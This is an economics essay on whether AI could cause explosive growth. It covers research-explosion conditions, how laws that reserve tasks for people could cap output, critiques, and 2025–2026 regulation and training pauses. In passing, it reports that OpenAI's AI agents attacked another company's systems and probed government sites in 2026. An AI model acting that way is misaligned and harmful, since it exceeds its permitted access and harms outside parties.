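He argues that the usual idea production function is a poor guide because it implies that enough first-year students could replace a leading researcher. He therefore separates AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, which is how much research it gets out of each chip on those tasks. Raising efficiency is like adding more AI researchers. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, whereas human researchers become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves.

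Efficiency gains have to satisfy a version of Jones's condition. When the number of chips is constant, AI labour can grow only through better software, so the fixed-factor share is 1. The condition then becomes λσ/(1−φ) > 1, where σ is the percentage rise in AI labour from 1% better software. The ratio for the whole American economy, one third, would fall far short of this, but software appears to improve more easily. Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both in logarithms, gives 1.07, just above the threshold. Other published estimates range from about 0.8 to 4.

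For capability, he used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would take. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this progress to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still requires people. The ratio for capability is 3.45, well above 1.

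Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

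The result also depends on how research effort is measured. If effort grew 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, for example because researchers also had more chips for experiments, the ratio for efficiency would be 0.96 and progress would slow. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips used for experiments and for training, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop the acceleration.

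Adding hardware makes acceleration easier because fewer inputs are then fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, about 65% for better chip designs alone, and 80% for producing more chips alone. It gives only a verbal argument for these estimates.

### What growth and AI research show now

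Economic growth has not yet accelerated, and Jones still puts American growth at about 2% a year in his 2026 article. Davidson reports that William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a growth explosion in American data up to 2014, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests gave evidence against an explosion, and the other two implied one only around 2100. His data end before the recent progress in AI.

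AI research may be changing much faster. AI companies report that AI has sped up their research, but each publishes different statistics, and Tadepalli thinks it is unclear whether these are the right ones for forecasting an explosion. In a 2026 study he cites, Favaro and Wright sorted Anthropic's research on its AI models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so others cannot use their data to estimate when AI might do the rest.

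AI research can change rapidly while the economy grows steadily. If software is 2% of output and other tasks are hard to replace, even perfect automation of software would barely show in national statistics. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, AI adds only about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth before 2060, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Their faster scenario will be easier to check because it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, and passes 6% by 2030.

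## Could regulation and other institutions hold back AI-driven growth?

The models in which AI causes explosive growth assume that firms are allowed to use AI for any task and to build as much of it as they can pay for. Governments, courts, professional bodies and the AI companies themselves could restrict both. A restriction's effect on growth depends on which part of the models it changes.

### What institutions can change in the models

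Institutions can slow AI research or investment, for example by requiring licences for large training runs. In the growth equation derived from Kremer's model, this lowers the multiplier m, which delays the growth explosion but doesn't prevent it.

Regulation and other institutions can reserve tasks for people, for example through laws that require a human judge or doctor. What people earn from these tasks then adds to the fixed-factor share, and if that share becomes large enough, growth cannot explode.

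Limits on power, land or chips have the same effect if they are permanent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy and build on nearly 100 times as much land before reaching physical limits, so legal limits could constrain growth long before physical ones do. But if officials approve more power stations every year, the limit only delays growth.

Finally, institutions can weaken ownership of what AI produces. Companies invest less if copyright law keeps data out of training or if they cannot keep what their AI systems earn. This slows growth, as in the GATE model when investors ignore part of the value of AI research, but does not change the condition for explosive growth.

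Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technical progress shows the size of such delays:

growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Here s is the share of output invested and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. Starting from their case of 30% growth (s = 20%, c = $15,000), rules that doubled the cost of every AI system would cut growth to 18.5%, and weak property rights that halved investment would cut it to 15%. Rules would have to make AI systems about 27 times as expensive to bring growth down to 3% through cost alone. The formula somewhat overstates growth because it ignores the cost of replacing worn-out chips.

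### How many tasks would a law have to reserve?

Suppose people must do certain tasks, their number is constant, and the reserved tasks always earn the same share of output, v. If land and other fixed inputs earn a share x, the explosion condition becomes:

λσ/(1−φ) > x + v

The table assumes σ = 1, λ = 3/4 and x = 10%, and compares the value of φ that fits American research data with the one Jones chose for his model of industrialization. The last row adds the assumption that the law reserves the same share of research work for people, for instance by requiring them to approve and supervise experiments. AI can then scale up only the rest of the research effort, so the left side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − v.

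| | φ = −1.25 | φ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/(1−φ) | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Reserved share that prevents an explosion, production only | 23% | impossible (140%) |
| Reserved share that prevents an explosion, production and research | 18% | 56% |

Based on the American data, a law could prevent a growth explosion by reserving for people tasks that earn 23% of output. If labour earns two thirds of output, as in Jones's model, that is about a third of what workers now earn. Rules for courts and hospitals alone would probably not cover that much work, but rules for most work that affects people's health, money or legal rights might.

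At φ = 1/2, the scale effect is so strong that reserving production tasks for humans cannot prevent an explosion. With λ = 3/4, this is true for any φ above 1/4. Stopping the acceleration would then require a law that also reserved much of research for humans.

A law that reserves exactly 23% is just enough to prevent an explosion in the model, and output keeps growing at a constant rate that could be very high. Growth fades over time only if the reserved share is larger, and it fades slowly if the share is only slightly larger.

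### A ceiling on output

The constant share in this calculation assumes that an elasticity of substitution of 1 connects reserved tasks and automated ones. If the reserved tasks are harder to replace, with an elasticity η below 1, any reserved share puts a ceiling on output, as weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's model. Take η = 1/2, and let P be the work people do in reserved tasks and M the work machines do in all the others, both set to 1 before automation:

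output = 1 / (v/P + (1−v)/M)

As M grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and output approaches P/v. If the law reserves 10% of tasks, output cannot exceed ten times its original level. The ceiling rises to 100 times that level if all the displaced workers move into the reserved tasks and do them equally well, because P is then ten times as large.

For other elasticities, the ceiling is (1/v)^(η/(1−η)), multiplied by 1/v if displaced workers move. The lower figure in each table cell assumes that no displaced workers move, and the higher figure assumes that they all do.

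| η | 5% of tasks reserved | 10% reserved | 25% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 to 72 times | 2.7 to 27 times | 1.8 to 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 20 to 400 times | 10 to 100 times | 4 to 16 times |
| 0.7 | 1,100 to 22,000 times | 215 to 2,150 times | 25 to 102 times |

These ceilings limit how far output can rise, but not necessarily how fast. An economy growing 30% a year needs about 13 years to become 27 times as large. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu do not think that reserved tasks rule out explosive growth. Even in their pessimistic case, where people keep a quarter of all tasks and η is one third, output can rise eightfold. Over a decade, that is 23% a year, somewhat below the 30% that counts as explosive.

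The ceiling also depends on how much human work a law requires. A law that makes a doctor examine each patient requires hours of work, while one that only makes a doctor sign the machine's recommendation requires seconds, so each doctor can serve many times more patients. A rule requiring "human oversight" could therefore be a tight limit or almost no limit.

### Would the rules last?

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth. Training advanced AI takes huge data centres, which governments can easily find, so Erdil and Besiroglu think rules on training runs above roughly 10^27 calculations would be enforceable for some time. Governments could also ban AI from certain work or interpret copyright in ways that make it hard to profit from AI.

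Their main reason for doubt is that such rules would have to hold for decades, perhaps worldwide, while better software reduces the computing power needed to train AI. They cite estimates from computer vision in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 or 16 months. At these rates, a system that takes 10^29 calculations to train today, a hundred times the threshold, would need less than the threshold in about five or nine years. Governments would then have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor more and more computers.

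They also point to England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. This example shows that a country can hardly keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can limit a technology's use at home, where officials can inspect a hospital or refuse a building permit. In the models of Ngai and of Parente and Prescott, restrictions at home delayed industrialization by decades or centuries, although a constant barrier never prevented it.

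Erdil and Besiroglu rate it "unlikely" (a probability of 10–33%, by their definition) that regulation will block explosive growth. They give the same rating to obstacles from scarce inputs, slow automation and AI systems that do not reliably do what people want. If each of the four independently had a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one did would be 59%. The obstacles are not independent, as they point out, so the true figure should be lower. Regulation could therefore matter a good deal to the forecast even though it probably will not block explosive growth by itself.

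### Hammond's critique

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), argues that explosive growth follows trivially from the assumptions of such models. In the simplest version, output is proportional to capital raised to a power. Growth fades if the power is below 1 and output reaches infinity if it is above 1, so when the power is close to 1, a tiny error in it can switch the prediction from one outcome to the other.

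This objection is weaker against a model with ideas, where growth can explode with any fixed-factor share below about a third, based on American research data. Hammond replies that he expects the return on research behind that threshold to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. Institutions would matter more if research had weak returns. For example, if the ratio λ/(1−φ) fell from 0.33 to 0.15 and fixed inputs earned 10% of output, reserving another 5% for people would be enough to prevent an explosion.

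He also doubts that demand would keep up. Machines can already pour coffee, but richer customers still pay people to do it, so baristas in Washington earn $17.47 an hour plus tips, compared with an average wage of $2–3 in India. If customers keep paying for human work, their preferences would reserve some tasks for people, much as a law would. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this very unlikely to block explosive growth, because they expect people to insist on human work in only 5–10% of tasks and think other goods could replace that work fairly easily.

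Hammond thinks technology and institutions are the main causes of long-run living standards. He notes that people who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40% of the wage gap with people born there. Their skills have not changed, so American technology and institutions must account for the gain. But AI workers would be in the same position as these migrants, since companies would run them inside rich economies. The evidence therefore supports his view of why some countries are rich, without showing that adding workers to a rich country would fail to raise growth.

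Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, possibly dramatically, but struggles to imagine 30% a year lasting. He thinks present institutions could not handle even a fraction of that growth, and that breaking through legal obstacles would require "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. China grew 10% a year for long periods, but from a much lower base. Hammond does not estimate how fast institutions can adapt.

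### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of earlier inventions to forecast slower economic change. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

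Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see safety as the main limit on AI adoption in work where errors are costly, and regulators often enforce that limit. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution can be sensible. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

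Outside such work, they stress that people spend little time using AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. By the estimate they cite, this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

In the growth models, most of this counts as delay. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do, mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and partly because of regulation. If machines never took over this work, it would count as a reserved task and could cap output. They do not say what share of output such work would earn, so it is unclear whether it would pass the 23% threshold.

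They think regulation can speed up the adoption of a new technology as well as slow it. A 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid helped online trade grow in the United States, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to many more registered drones and certified pilots. Rules that settle who is liable when AI makes a mistake could likewise speed up its use.

### When slow adoption is the better choice

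A society might want to delay AI even if it expects large gains. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it is harmful, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the power of the technology. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will happen.

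A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which is:

chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In one example, the best time to switch to the new technology is after about 19 years if it improves by 3% or 4% a year, and after about 30 years if it improves by 4.8%. This is for a case with a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, where a dangerous one causes disaster with 10% probability each year. A disaster would leave half of the sectors stuck with the technology and do damage equal to 1.5 times what it produces. The new technology starts 20% more productive than the old one, which improves by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 5% a year.

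Faster growth can thus justify more delay. It makes the damage grow faster, and it makes a few lost years matter less because so much of the benefit lies in the future. Firms would switch too early because they do not bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ by sector or, if these are impractical, a ban in the riskiest sectors until the danger is small enough. Such a ban would reserve tasks temporarily.

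The model does not cover explosive growth, because it requires the new technology to grow more slowly than people discount the future. Otherwise, the total value of output would be infinite. Growth of 30% a year violates this condition at any ordinary discount rate. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), regulators learn from real use, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if a sector can switch back.

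### Competition between states

A government that thinks slow adoption is wise may still fear that a rival will adopt AI faster. If one country's economy grew 30% a year and another's grew 2%, the first would grow about 11-fold relative to the second in a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, so they compare its regulation to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

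Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for civilian uses of AI. States raced to build weapons but not unsafe reactors, because an accident would mainly harm their own people. Public opposition held back nuclear power in many countries even though others kept building. They exclude military AI from this argument.

The comparison with reactors fits a faulty medical system or a badly run welfare office. It fits less well if lax rules also let a country build more AI workers and speed up research, because the country then gains military and economic power over others. Rules on using AI in particular jobs are therefore more likely to survive international competition than limits on research or computing power. These job rules add to the fixed-factor share, so the restrictions that matter most for explosive growth may survive, provided they cover enough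 of the economy.

### The rules and pauses of 2025 and 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements, including human oversight, for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring. These requirements would reserve some tasks for people and raise the cost of using AI in others. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, before they took effect, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

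California lawmakers have tried to ban firing people based on an AI's decision alone. This would reserve a task for humans, but a tiny one. If every worker were dismissed once in ten years and each decision took a manager ten hours, the reserved work would be one hour per worker per year, or about 0.06% of working time. By the ceiling formula with η = 1/2, even this small share would eventually limit output if nothing could replace the reserved work, but only after output had risen more than a thousandfold.

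Texas has limited data centres' access to power. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres applying to connect to the state's grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals for those using 75 megawatts or more (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). By then, companies had requested grid connections for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), while the state's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

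In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centres. The state resumed issuing them in mid-November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

The pause lasts at least four months and so far applies in only one state. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that some of the audits would have happened anyway. The headline figure of 474 gigawatts includes many projects that companies may never build. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first group review. But it conditionally placed 204 projects in its top tier, and their 66 gigawatts equal almost three quarters of the state's record demand. Texas is therefore deciding how quickly to add this demand,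 and has not set a permanent limit on it.

Still, the audit illustrates Hammond's point about the speed of institutions. In an economy growing 30% a year, output would rise by almost 10% between the order and the deadline for the reports.

AI companies have slowed their own research. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, with no end date, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

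These pauses slow research without changing the explosion condition. At the 131-day doubling time in the METR data that Tadepalli used, two weeks without any progress would set AI back by about a tenth of a doubling. An open-ended pause could set it back much further, but rivals who kept training would make up part of the loss.

Ordinary firms are also slow to change. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take about 13 more years for every firm to use AI at all. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but it does not show whether rules, habits or the limits of the technology are holding firms back. AI that could do a whole job might also spread faster.

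| Measure | What it changes | Size so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Reserves tasks and raises costs | None before December 2027 |
| Ban on AI-only firing | Reserves a task | Far below 1% of work |
| Texas grid pause | Limits power | At least four months, one state |
| Company training pauses | Slow research | Two weeks to open-ended |
| Slow adoption by US firms | Delays investment and use | Up 4 points in eight months |

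No measure in the table reserves close to 23% of output, and only the company pauses directly slow AI research. On present evidence, institutions are delaying AI's economic effects by months or years. This is weak evidence about what rules governments would write for AI that can replace most workers, because they have not had to write any.

### Do larger stakes loosen rules or tighten them?

Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that a more valuable technology faces weaker restrictions, because forgoing it means giving up more, but they leave the question open. The European postponement fits this view, but Texas tightened its rules as planned investment grew. Abbott had welcomed the AI industry before he ordered the audit, and both Democrats and Republicans opposed local projects over water, pollution and grid reliability (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

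In November Abbott lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers could pass stricter rules. Elections involve many issues, so the result does not show that data centres decided this one. The state had already issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

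As an industry grows, its rules can become tighter if the people who bear the costs are not the ones who gain. A data centre's users and shareholders may live anywhere, while its noise and water use affect its neighbours, so expanding the industry increases opposition as well as gains.

Reserved tasks create a similar conflict. In the example with η = 1/2 and 10% of tasks reserved, suppose machines become ten times as productive and nobody changes jobs. The reserved workers' share of output rises from 10% to 53%, which gives them a strong reason to defend the law. But abolishing it would raise output from 5.3 to 10 times its original level. That gain is 1.7 times the reserved workers' income, so the winners could compensate them in full, as in the guild example. If machines become 100 times as productive, the gain is almost 11 times their income.

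Larger potential gains should therefore lead governments to loosen rules, if they can collect enough of those gains to compensate the people who lose out. Collecting them is harder if the companies that own the machines earn their profits in another country.
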